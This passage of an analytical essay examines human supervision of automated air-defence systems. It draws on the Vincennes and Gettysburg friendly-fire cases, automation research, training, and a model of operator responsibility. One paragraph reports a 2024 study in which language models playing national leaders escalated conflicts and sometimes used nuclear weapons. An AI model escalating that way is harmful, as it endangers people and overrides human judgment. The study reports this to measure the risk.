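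Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation generally improved performance while it worked and worsened it when it failed. The harm was greatest once the machine went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that they had not found this trade-off among licensed operators in nuclear plant simulators. Professionals who know a plant well may keep track of it in ways that students in a laboratory don't. There is therefore good laboratory evidence that being out of the loop harms performance, but nobody knows how large the effect is for an experienced Aegis crew.

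David Woods, who studied cockpit surprises with Sarter, has described how events can overtake people who cope well at first. Trouble creates extra work when there is least time for it. A failing sensor, for example, produces contacts that someone has to explain, while superiors call to ask what is happening. Automation can hide the early stage of a growing problem by compensating for it until the automation reaches its limit.

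The crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell behind the autopilot over the Pacific in February 1985. One engine lost power, and the autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust while the crew worked on the engine and the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. Operators can fall behind in a similar way when software labels and ranks tracks during a growing raid, because the screen stays orderly while the number of unchecked labels rises.

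### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data recordings. The times below are approximate.

| Local time | What the aircraft did | What the crew did or believed |
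|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Takes off and starts to climb | Radar detects it 47 nautical miles away |
| 10:18–10:19 | Replies to IFF in the mode airliners use | An operator looks for it in the airline timetable and doesn't find it |
| 10:20 | Keeps climbing | A military IFF reply appears, and someone calls out "F-14" |
| 10:21 | Keeps climbing | A gun jams and the ship turns hard; the captain plans to fire at 20 miles |
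| 10:22 | Comes within about 20 miles | The captain holds fire; an officer says it may be an airliner |
| 10:23 | Keeps climbing, at about 380 knots | Operators report that it is descending and speeding up |
| 10:24 | Climbs past 12,000 feet | The captain authorises the launch, and two missiles hit |

Several of the crew's errors involved information that had been right a few minutes earlier. The timetable listed the flight, but the plane took off 27 minutes late. The military IFF reply probably came from a different aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. While the airliner was near the airport, the operator had set the equipment to receive replies from the airliner's distance, and he did not adjust the setting as it flew away.

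The track number also went out of date. The Vincennes first tracked the aircraft as 4474, while the frigate Sides tracked it as 4131. When the ships' computers matched the two tracks, they kept 4131. According to later analysis, including a 1992 thesis by Dotterway at the Naval Postgraduate School, the system then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was descending more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who looked up 4474 would have read the wrong aircraft's falling altitude.

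That would explain how a crew with an accurate display came to report a descent. But several people remembered a descent, and it is hard to show that each of them had used the old number or heard from someone who had. Fogarty's investigation put more weight on stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which the key operators, once they believed they were tracking an F-14, unconsciously read the data to fit an attack. Both explanations may be right, since a single false reading would have convinced a crew that already expected a dive.

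The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The airliner climbed at an average of about 1,900 feet a minute, so two altitude readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 300 feet, and there was time to compare them. The large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small screen, remember it, read it again and work out the trend. This made people likely to skip an otherwise easy check during a gunfight.

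The captain of the frigate Sides had the same few minutes and less advanced equipment, and he judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The Sides wasn't fighting gunboats or in the aircraft's apparent path, so this rough comparison can't show that the Vincennes crew had an easy decision. It does suggest that the aircraft's speed mattered less than everything else the Vincennes crew was doing, some of which resulted from their captain's choice to take the ship towards the gunboats.

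### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group when it fired on two US Navy jets in December 2024. Marine Corps Times gives the most detailed timeline, based on the Navy's 152-page investigation. It uses universal time, which is three hours behind Yemen, and puts the first launch at about 2:25 a.m. Yemen time. The War Zone puts the event shortly before 2 a.m. local time, but the intervals between events matter more than this difference.

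At about 5 p.m. on 21 December, the strike group launched aircraft against Houthi targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg had not helped plan the strike. Its watch did not understand the timing or how the aircraft would return, according to the investigation as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

From about 6 p.m. until just after 9, the ship lost Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to object.

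Later in the evening, as the defending aircraft were returning to the carrier, the watch in the combat information centre changed over, and the cruiser reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land. The radar on an E-2D early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. The ship's IFF equipment was malfunctioning, but the new watch did not know. Some radio messages went unanswered, and people on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

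The returning jets therefore appeared as unknown contacts, and the Gettysburg's crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. At 11:25 p.m. the ship fired at the first jet, whose crew ejected just before the missile hit. At about that time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact the ship's crew had labelled a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." At 11:26 the ship fired at a second jet, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The ship's crew also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire.

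Marine Corps Times quotes the finding that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for "almost five minutes" after the first report. Others did call to cease fire, but The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear them.

The strike group's commanders supervised the cruiser through a human form of management by exception, in which its crew could fire unless someone above them objected. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports the finding that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. He or his staff had about a minute to do so. An objection later in the five minutes could have protected only the third aircraft.

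### A blank where a reply should be

The unknown IFF fault probably did more damage than a known one would have, because it changed what a missing reply meant. Suppose that nine in ten unidentified contacts near the carrier are friendly, that the rest are enemy missiles, which never give a valid reply, and that working equipment gets a reply from 98 percent of friends. A contact that doesn't reply then has about a 15 percent chance of being friendly. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, the chance rises to about 82 percent. The screen looks the same in both cases, but the previous watch could have warned the next one about the fault in about five seconds.

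The equipment had been failing for weeks. Operators said old IFF data stayed on the screen and encrypted Mode 5 replies did not appear. A Navy official told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. No other US ship is known to have shot down a friendly jet in that campaign, so the fault alone probably did not cause the accident. But few other ships had friendly jets approaching just after a missile attack with so much else out of order.

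Before the Navy released its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He writes that the system won't fire at a target that gives a valid Mode 5 reply, and that one operator got such a reply from the jet. The ship then shut down part of its radar coverage for the helicopter and lost the track. When the radar detected the jet again, someone labelled it a missile.

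Eyer also says that another operator correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions, but the operator reported this by pressing a button and the message got stuck in the computer. If so, the ship's electronic support worked, but the captain never heard the result. A spoken report would have bypassed the computer, as the loudspeaker did on the Stark. Eyer relied partly on unnamed sources, and the published parts of the investigation don't confirm these details.

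### How much of this was speed?

The investigation found that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted by Task & Purpose. According to The Washington Times (2025), "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. The investigation concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain.

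That standard is demanding, because people on the carrier knew that jets were about to land, while the captain had only the information that reached him. The investigation partly recognises this, since it says that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The table separates the conditions by when they arose. The last column is an inference, not a Navy finding.

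| Condition | When it arose | Would another minute before the first launch have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Little practice with the carrier's aircraft | Weeks earlier | No |
| Return plan poorly understood | Hours earlier | Perhaps, if someone had asked the carrier |
| Watch unaware of the IFF fault | At the change of watch | Only if someone had passed on the warning |
| Reduced radar coverage | Until shortly before the launches | Yes, by showing more of the jets' approach |
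| Calls to stop not getting through | During the launches | Perhaps, if the caller had persisted |

Training explains much of the first two rows. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group, and The Aviationist reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames the lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and the crew's failure to challenge the decision. It doesn't mention the IFF or data link faults. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed, but also describes the IFF malfunction and the $55 million the Navy has spent correcting problems in Aegis.

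Fatigue is harder to assess. According to a Business Insider report republished by Ubirata Online, investigators thought fatigue may have played a role. The cruiser had been fighting off drones and missiles shortly before, and there was some confusion about whether the attack had ended. But the public accounts don't include how long the key people had been awake, and those on the new watch had only just taken over.

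Trust in the equipment connects several of these causes. Investigators found that people throughout the chain of command relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The crew could have worked around every fault in the table if they'd had an hour to decide, so time pressure mattered. But in the minutes they had, one fact from outside the ship would probably have helped them more than extra time.

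### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Another shootdown, in March 2026, may or may not belong with these cases. CENTCOM's official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15E jets during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, but it doesn't name the weapon. The jets came down over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, and all six crew members ejected safely.

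The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot down all three. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official statement, because "air defences" can include fighters, but Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls the claim uncorroborated. He also reports that three pilots said in a June interview on Iranian state television that their own low-level raid had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

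CENTCOM said in March that the cause was under investigation, and no published findings have settled it. If a pilot fired, investigators need to know what he saw and what ground controllers told him. If a missile battery fired, they need to know its mode, its identification settings and its links to other units. Until they publish the cause, the case is evidence that friendly fire still happens in crowded airspace, but not that automation caused this incident.

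### Could opposing systems escalate by themselves?

Everyone in the Truman's strike group was on the same side and could, in principle, talk to everyone else, yet almost five minutes passed without an order to stop. Two opposing forces would find it much harder to stop an exchange that neither wanted. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, discusses this danger as a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018), by analogy with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down sharply within minutes.

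During the crash, a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover. No comparable authority can impose a pause on two hostile armed forces.

The rules that people give the machines determine whether an exchange of fire grows, and the machines' speed determines whether leaders can intervene before it does. Suppose each shot by one side triggers an average of half a shot by the other. A first mistaken shot then leads to about two shots in total, and the exchange dies out however fast the machines are. If each shot triggers one and a half, the tenth response involves about 58 shots. At ten seconds per response, the exchange reaches that size in less than two minutes.

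Purely defensive systems probably belong to the first case. A ship's gun that fires only at approaching missiles stops when no more are coming. The danger is greater when a system is allowed to attack whatever fired at it, as with missiles that home on radars, because the other side's response then gives the system a new target.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND wargame about a fictional crisis in East Asia between forces with many autonomous systems. Players changed how much their systems could do without permission, partly to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game is a useful example of how this could happen, but it can't show how likely it is in a real crisis, because it was only one game and someone had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave.

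Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five language models, since replaced by much newer ones, play national leaders. All five showed some escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The simulated countries took turns with no time limit, so the experiment is evidence about the models' judgment but provides little evidence about what happens when machines act faster than their supervisors can follow.

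In other wargames, however, Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This is consistent with what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a US surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate. Uncrewed systems may therefore make a crisis easier to contain, provided that people still choose the response.

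The Vincennes case also involved that kind of delay. Many Iranian leaders believed the United States had shot down the airliner deliberately, which gave them a strong reason to retaliate. But no Iranian system fired back automatically, and the government had days to decide how to respond. It took the case to the UN Security Council, and about two weeks after the shootdown it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

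## What helps operators stay in control?

An operator at a console often has less than a minute to choose a response. Engineers and trainers have tried to help by automating more of the work at busy times, improving the displays, changing how crews train, and having software suggest a response. Each approach has some support from experiments, but very little of it comes from people supervising live sensors.

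### Handing over work at busy times

Adaptive automation gives tasks to the machine when the operator is overloaded and returns them later. It is meant to keep crews from being overwhelmed in a raid, which can happen if they do everything by hand, and from losing track of what the machine is doing, which can happen if they leave everything to it. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list the possible triggers for shifting tasks as an event, the operator's performance, bodily signs, a model of the operator, or some combination of these.

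An event can trigger automation. For example, an aircraft could switch on all its defences when the pilot begins a certain type of attack. Crews can learn event triggers in advance, but planners must have foreseen the event, and the automation switches on whether or not the pilot needs help. A trigger based on performance responds to the individual, but only after the person has started to do badly. Heart rate or pupil size might give an earlier warning if the readings were less noisy. A model can estimate workload from the tasks under way, but it usually doesn't account for differences between operators.

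Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger on 16 young adults supervising a simulated drone and ground robot. Participants identified targets in the drone's pictures, sent the robot around obstacles, answered radio calls and pressed a key whenever a symbol on the map moved. Halfway through some of the five-minute missions, software took over identifying targets. It always did so in one condition, but in the adaptive condition it did so only if the person had noticed too few of the first four movements, with the threshold set at half. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the mission.

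| | No help | Help for everyone | Help only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The software clearly helped, since people noticed almost twice as many movements even when everyone got it automatically. The extra benefit from adapting it to the individual is much more doubtful. People noticed 15 percentage points more movements in the adaptive missions than in the missions where everyone got help. But almost everyone missed too many movements, so the software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the others. Adapting therefore can't explain much of the gap, which might be due to chance or to some difference between the conditions that the paper doesn't describe.

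Tjerk de Greef and colleagues tested something closer to air defence in 2010, with naval officers at a prototype combat console. The software could take over individual tracks, so an officer could handle the doubtful aircraft and leave the routine ones to the software. It also kept its own assessment of each track separate from the officer's, which made disagreements visible. The results favoured this adaptive arrangement. The officers' experience makes this better evidence for warships than the drone experiment, but it was a small trial of a prototype, run by the people who designed it.

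*Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) looks closely at the switch between manual and automatic control, which neither test did. Rowan, a US Army officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, ran three studies with 40 people in each. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching warning lights, answering radio calls and managing fuel. In the third study, nearly all participants were serving military personnel, and the joystick task changed between manual and automatic during a single 20-minute run.

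Automation reduced the average workload rating from about 51 to 37 out of 100. But people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, were larger in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before it. Rowan concludes that a switch can raise workload for up to 30 seconds. A 30-second rise would last for half of the one-minute window in the earlier missile example and all of the ten-second one.

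The burst of effort probably lasts 30 seconds at most. Rowan compared average pupil size over periods of 5, 15, 30 and 60 seconds, and a burst lasting only 10 seconds could raise the 30-second average. Each run also included easy and hard versions of the other tasks, so at least one of the changes in every run altered their difficulty. Performance scores did not change measurably around the switches, although the software recorded them only every five seconds. Since the switches followed a timetable, the study can't show how people cope when a machine takes over because they are already struggling.

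More worryingly, 15 of the 40 participants did not immediately notice that the joystick task had switched to automatic, even though they had been trained to recognise the change and the system gave six different cues. An operator who misses a switch back to manual may leave a task undone because they think the machine is still doing it.

One way to make a switch harder to miss is to have the operator carry it out. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this on 24 US Army pilots, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. The pilots did similar tasks in four ten-minute sessions. When a model estimated that workload was too high, the software either took over a task (a forced handoff) or suggested that the pilot hand it over (a voluntary one). In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the levels at which the software would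 act.

| Average score | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the current situation, out of 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what would happen next, out of 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task, out of 100 | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

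Voluntary handoffs led to much better understanding and radio scores. The partial eta squared for understanding was 0.63, and researchers usually call 0.14 large. But to measure understanding, pilots were asked, among other things, which tasks had been automatic, and people can more easily remember a switch they made themselves. Pilots also spent about half as much of their viewing time on the automated fuel task when handoffs were voluntary, which suggests that they trusted the software more when they had chosen to use it.

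Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and hurt both multitasking and the ability to predict what would happen next, so they recommend leaving it off in demanding phases of flight. In their published averages, however, prediction and multitasking were better with the panel, workload ratings barely differed, and only understanding was somewhat worse. Either the averages contain errors or much of the conclusion is backwards, and designers should find out which before they follow the recommendation.

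Voluntary handoffs look like the better default, but an operator who is too busy to keep up may also be too busy to notice a suggestion. A forced handoff solves that problem but creates the one Rowan found. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, favour adaptive automation but acknowledge a criticism by Billings and Woods that it could make systems less predictable. This unpredictability is its main failure, because adaptive automation changes who is doing what when the operator has the least attention to spare for finding out.

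### Displays that show the trend

In 1990, two years after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers watched experienced officers handle simulated incidents near a coast, involving a mix of airliners, fighters and ships whose intentions were unclear. Even these officers sometimes lost track of the situation with the displays they had.

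The researchers built a prototype display around how such officers seemed to think. Officers either recognised a familiar pattern or looked for a story that explained the evidence, and they rarely compared a long list of options. The display therefore had to show patterns and evidence instead of separate numbers. One panel plotted a track's height against its distance from the ship and kept its past positions visible. Another listed the evidence for and against the track being a threat, and a timeline showed when each planned response, such as a radio warning, was due.

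Operators on the Vincennes had to work out the airliner's altitude trend from memory. The new height panel dealt with this problem by showing a climbing aircraft as a rising line. It might even have exposed the suspected mix-up over track numbers, because the descending US Navy aircraft's line would have appeared at the wrong distance.

Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins reported a test of the prototype in 1996. Eight experienced teams of naval officers worked through demanding scenarios with or without the prototype added to their usual system. With it, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early in the scenario and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Less of their communication was about clarifying the situation.

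Identifying critical contacts earlier is the most useful of these results because it gives the crew more time to decide. The other two are harder to interpret. More defensive actions are an improvement if they are radio warnings to an aircraft that really is a threat, but a crew that fires sooner can also make a mistake sooner. Fewer clarifying messages could mean that people already had the information they needed, or that they stopped asking because the screen looked complete. On the Gettysburg, a few more questions between the ship and the carrier might have saved the jet. With only eight teams, the test also provided little evidence about rare errors such as firing on an airliner.

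Adding information to a screen can also do harm, because people can easily miss one change while they attend to another. Before their main experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues tested 16 people on the same drone and robot simulation without automated help. People noticed 35 percent of the symbol movements that happened while they were working on the drone's pictures, but only 13 percent of those that happened when the robot stopped and its status bar began to flash. The robot task itself may explain part of the gap, but an alert that draws the operator's eyes to one track probably makes a change in another easier to miss.

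The main weakness of a better display is that it presents bad data as clearly as good data. On the launcher that shot down Flight 752, a panel listing the evidence would have included the aircraft's false direction as evidence that it was a missile, which might have made the error more convincing. A height plot could have given the operator a reason for doubt, if the launcher measured height well enough.

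### Training crews to expect faults

A crew that knows how its equipment fails can sometimes spot bad data that looks normal on the screen. The Patriot crew that refused to fire at 15 false missiles in 2003 had learned how its system could fail from losing an aircraft the day before. Training should be able to teach crews about such failures without a fatal accident.

After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley's team recommended that the Army redefine the Patriot crew's job as supervision and train crews to a much higher standard. The Army set up advanced courses for selected Patriot soldiers, including one nicknamed Top Gun. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because shootdowns of friendly aircraft are too rare to compare before and after, and the crews in the Army's 2006 software test had again been poorly trained. In 2019, Drzymala and colleagues still found that the field had largely neglected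 supervisory skills.

Supervision is hard to assess partly because good and bad supervision look the same when the machine is right. An examiner can see whether a crew presses the correct keys in the correct order, but a crew that approves ten correct recommendations without looking gets the same result as one that checks each carefully. To tell the crews apart, the examiner has to make the machine give some wrong recommendations.

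Letting operators see automation make mistakes during training seems to make them check it more carefully. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed the plant's faults. Some saw the software make mistakes during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the mistakes later checked significantly more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, though their checking was often still incomplete. The experiment was small and used a plant simulator, so it is only indirect evidence about air defence, but it suggests that showing operators the software's mistakes works better than only warning them.

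A similar drill for a ship's crew could use the fault that the Gettysburg's watch did not know about. Trainers could secretly remove half of the friendly IFF replies while simulated aircraft return to a carrier. They would record how long the crew took to suspect the equipment, whether anyone called the carrier, and whether the outgoing watch told the next one. In the earlier example, an unidentified contact that didn't reply had about a 15 percent chance of being friendly when the equipment worked and an 82 percent chance when it was faulty. A crew that had practised with both working and faulty equipment would have a reason to ask which it had before treating silence as hostile.

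Some exercises must include no faults. If the IFF equipment failed in every drill, crews would learn to distrust it and might dismiss a real missile, which also gives no reply. The faults also need to vary, because a crew that has practised only with missing IFF replies may not think to check whether its radar points north.

Reviewing an exercise afterwards also matters. The crews in RAND's 1950s air-defence experiments discussed their results as a team, and TADMUS researchers later developed guided debriefs for ships' crews. In 2013, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from studies of debriefs, with 2,136 participants, and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 75th percentile. Most participants were not operating weapons, and it is easier to measure a crew's performance in the next exercise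 than to predict its performance in a war. Still, the benefit is large for a practice that needs no new equipment.

TADMUS also tested training in how a team shares information. Entin and Serfaty reported in 1999 that naval teams trained to recognise rising stress and change how they worked together performed better than before the training, and better than teams without it. One habit they practised was passing on information before anyone asked for it, so that under time pressure the person in charge doesn't have to ask and wait for an answer. In the Gettysburg case, someone on the carrier could have told the cruiser that the carrier's jets were about to land.

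The main weakness of training is that its effects fade. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles and found that people's performance fell by an average of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. That would take someone from the middle of a newly trained group to about the 8th percentile. People lost mental skills faster than physical ones. Skills for dealing with rare faults are especially vulnerable because a crew might go a year without needing them. People also leave. In a Patriot crew of three where everyone stays 18 months, a new person arrives every six months on average. So even a well-taught course can have little effect on the crew on duty two years later if the Army teaches it only once.

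### Letting software propose the plan

Software can produce a plan in seconds, and its performance doesn't decline without practice. The US Air Force tested AI planning aids in 2025 and 2026 in trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) and MASH. In DASH, battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, worked on simulated problems with and without software that suggested what to do.

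After the second DASH trial, the Air Force said that the software had made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. According to press accounts of a later trial, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 percent of which were acceptable, while the software took less than two minutes and at least 90 percent of its plans were acceptable.

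Those percentages depend on who judged the plans and what counted as acceptable. The comparison would be less convincing if the judges knew which plans came from software, or if the software's developers had helped set the criteria. The human planners' experience matters just as much. A success rate of 48 percent would be very low for qualified battle managers doing familiar work, so the problems may have been unusually hard, or the planners may have lacked their usual tools. Comparing the best of several companies' programs with the average person would also be unfair. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is due to the software unless the Air Force publishes its scoring method and the planners' experience.

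Earlier comments from the programme were less favourable. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude said that, in one comparison, software produced ten plans in about ten seconds while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's plans weren't necessarily all workable. The software may have improved between the trials, or the judges may have used a different standard.

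Checking a large number of plans can also use up the time the software saves. Suppose it offers ten plans, each with a 90 percent chance of being acceptable. If the mistakes are independent, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one plan is bad. An officer who takes two minutes to check each plan needs 20 minutes to check all ten, slightly longer than people took to write plans themselves. Checking only the software's first choice takes two minutes, but the officer then no longer compares it with anything else.

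How well people catch a bad recommendation seems to depend on how the software presents it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people matched friendly units against enemy targets in a simulated battle. One kind of aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distance and left the choice to the person. The others ranked the pairings, offered the best three, or recommended one. When the software was right, people decided more accurately with recommendations than with the list, and the single recommendation helped most. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply with all the recommending aids but not with the list.

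The fall was larger when the software was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent, presumably because people had more reason to trust it. An earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury also found that wrong advice did more harm when it came as a recommendation than when it came as information about the target. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information to a high level, but should leave people a real part in decisions unless the software is almost perfectly reliable.

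That advice is sensible for choosing which unit should attack a target, but harder to apply to air defence. The label "hostile" is technically information, but a crew with ten seconds will often treat it as a recommendation to fire. In both of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the computer had mislabelled the track before anyone chose a response. An aid that followed the advice would have to show the speed, height and missing identification reply behind the label, and the operator would need time to read them.

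The DASH results apply even less to that situation, because planning differs from supervising a live sensor. A planner starts with a description of the problem, including which targets are hostile, and the judges can check the plan against it, whereas an operator watching a radar has to decide whether the description is true. Given the wrong bearing from the launcher near Tehran, a planning aid could have recommended a sound way to intercept a cruise missile approaching from Iraq, and a panel of experts reading the same data might have marked the plan as acceptable. The main failure of these aids is that they can quickly produce a good plan from a wrong description of the problem.

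## Who is responsible when the machine is faster than its supervisor?

When a crew acts on a wrong description and shoots down a friendly aircraft, the question "Who was responsible?" can mean several things. Someone is causally responsible if their actions made a difference to the outcome, legally responsible if a court or military authority can punish them or order them to pay, and morally responsible if they deserve blame.

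A person who helps to cause harm is often not legally liable or morally to blame for it. Suppose a technician loads the wrong IFF codes because headquarters sent the wrong list, and a crew then fires on a friendly aircraft and kills people aboard. The technician helped to cause the deaths but probably broke no law and, with no reason to doubt the list, deserves little blame. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they contributed to the outcome and understood enough to have acted differently. A fast machine can undermine both conditions by leaving the operator too little time to find out what is happening or to change it.

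### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for the causal part. They ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the machine's output is known. If an observer who sees the machine's recommendation can always predict what will happen, the operator adds nothing. The operator's share is

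share = H(Z|Y)/H(Z)

where Z is the outcome (fire or hold fire), Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains when Y is known. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which gives 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty.

Suppose the machine recommends firing half the time, and the operator departs from 5 percent of its recommendations of each kind. Firing and holding fire are then equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the recommendation is

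−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

The operator therefore contributes about 29 percent. An operator who overrules only 1 percent of the recommendations contributes about 8 percent. Speed alone could cause that drop, because someone who overrules 5 percent of recommendations when there is time to check them all might check only one in five during a raid and accept the rest.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified autonomous weapon whose operator has independent information and uses it as well as possible. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20 percent. The share rose again if the designers and the operator had very different priorities. If the designers mostly feared missing a missile and the operator mostly feared hitting an airliner, for instance, the operator had reason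 to overrule even a much better machine.

In Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, students played factory inspectors. They judged from a rectangle's length whether it was a defective item or a sound one; defective items tended to be longer. The lengths of the two groups overlapped more for some students, which made those students poor judges. An automated aid showed its verdict as a red or green square. The accurate version of the aid was right 87 percent of the time and the poor version 69 percent. The first four rows of the table come from an experiment with 60 students and the last row from one with 30.

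| Student's own judgment | Aid | Best share, according to the model | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Poor | Sensitive, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

The poor judges with the accurate aid contributed almost four times as much as they should have, and the second experiment gave nearly the same result (43 percent). These judges would have scored better by copying the aid, so a larger human contribution does not prove better supervision.

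The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. Poor judges gave themselves an average of 2.5 with the accurate aid and 4.3 with the poor one. Across all six conditions, average ratings correlated closely with the measured shares, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge their contribution quite accurately. That seems slightly too strong, because although the students could tell in which conditions they mattered more, a rating of 2.5 out of 7 can't be checked against a share of 46 percent. Their opinion of the aid also influenced the ratings more than their measured contribution did.

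In a separate question, the students rated how much they agreed that a human using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". Average agreement was higher than the self-ratings in every condition, for example 4.3 against 2.5 for the poor judges with the accurate aid. Douer and Meyer put the two sets of answers on a common scale and conclude that people rate others much as they rate themselves. But the questions also differed in content, and the students may have thought that a person can contribute little and still be responsible. Neither experiment tested speed, since each rectangle stayed on the screen for up to 30 seconds.

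The measure gives odd results at the extremes. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets 100 percent, because the machine's output then doesn't help predict the outcome. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends gets 0, and so does one who checks every recommendation carefully and finds them all correct. The measure also counts every departure from the machine's recommendations equally, however much is at stake. In the earlier example, the operator's 8 percent might include every friendly aircraft that a wrong label had put in danger.

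Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time, which is its most important omission for air defence. In the model, management by consent and management by exception can give the operator the same share of responsibility, because the operator always makes the final decision. In a short decision window, the operator may not answer at all, in which case the system does not act under management by consent but does act under management by exception. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the measure on operators, also leaves more complex automation to later work.

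*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses a different test, under which a person is "in the loop" only if the process cannot produce a decision without them. A Patriot officer in semi-automatic mode who approves everything meets this test, because nothing fires until the officer presses the key. Yet the officer's share of responsibility under Douer and Meyer's measure is zero, because the officer has no influence on which launches happen. Both results are correct, but a prosecutor might care more that the officer pressed the key, while an engineer might care more that the officer's approval did not depend on the target.

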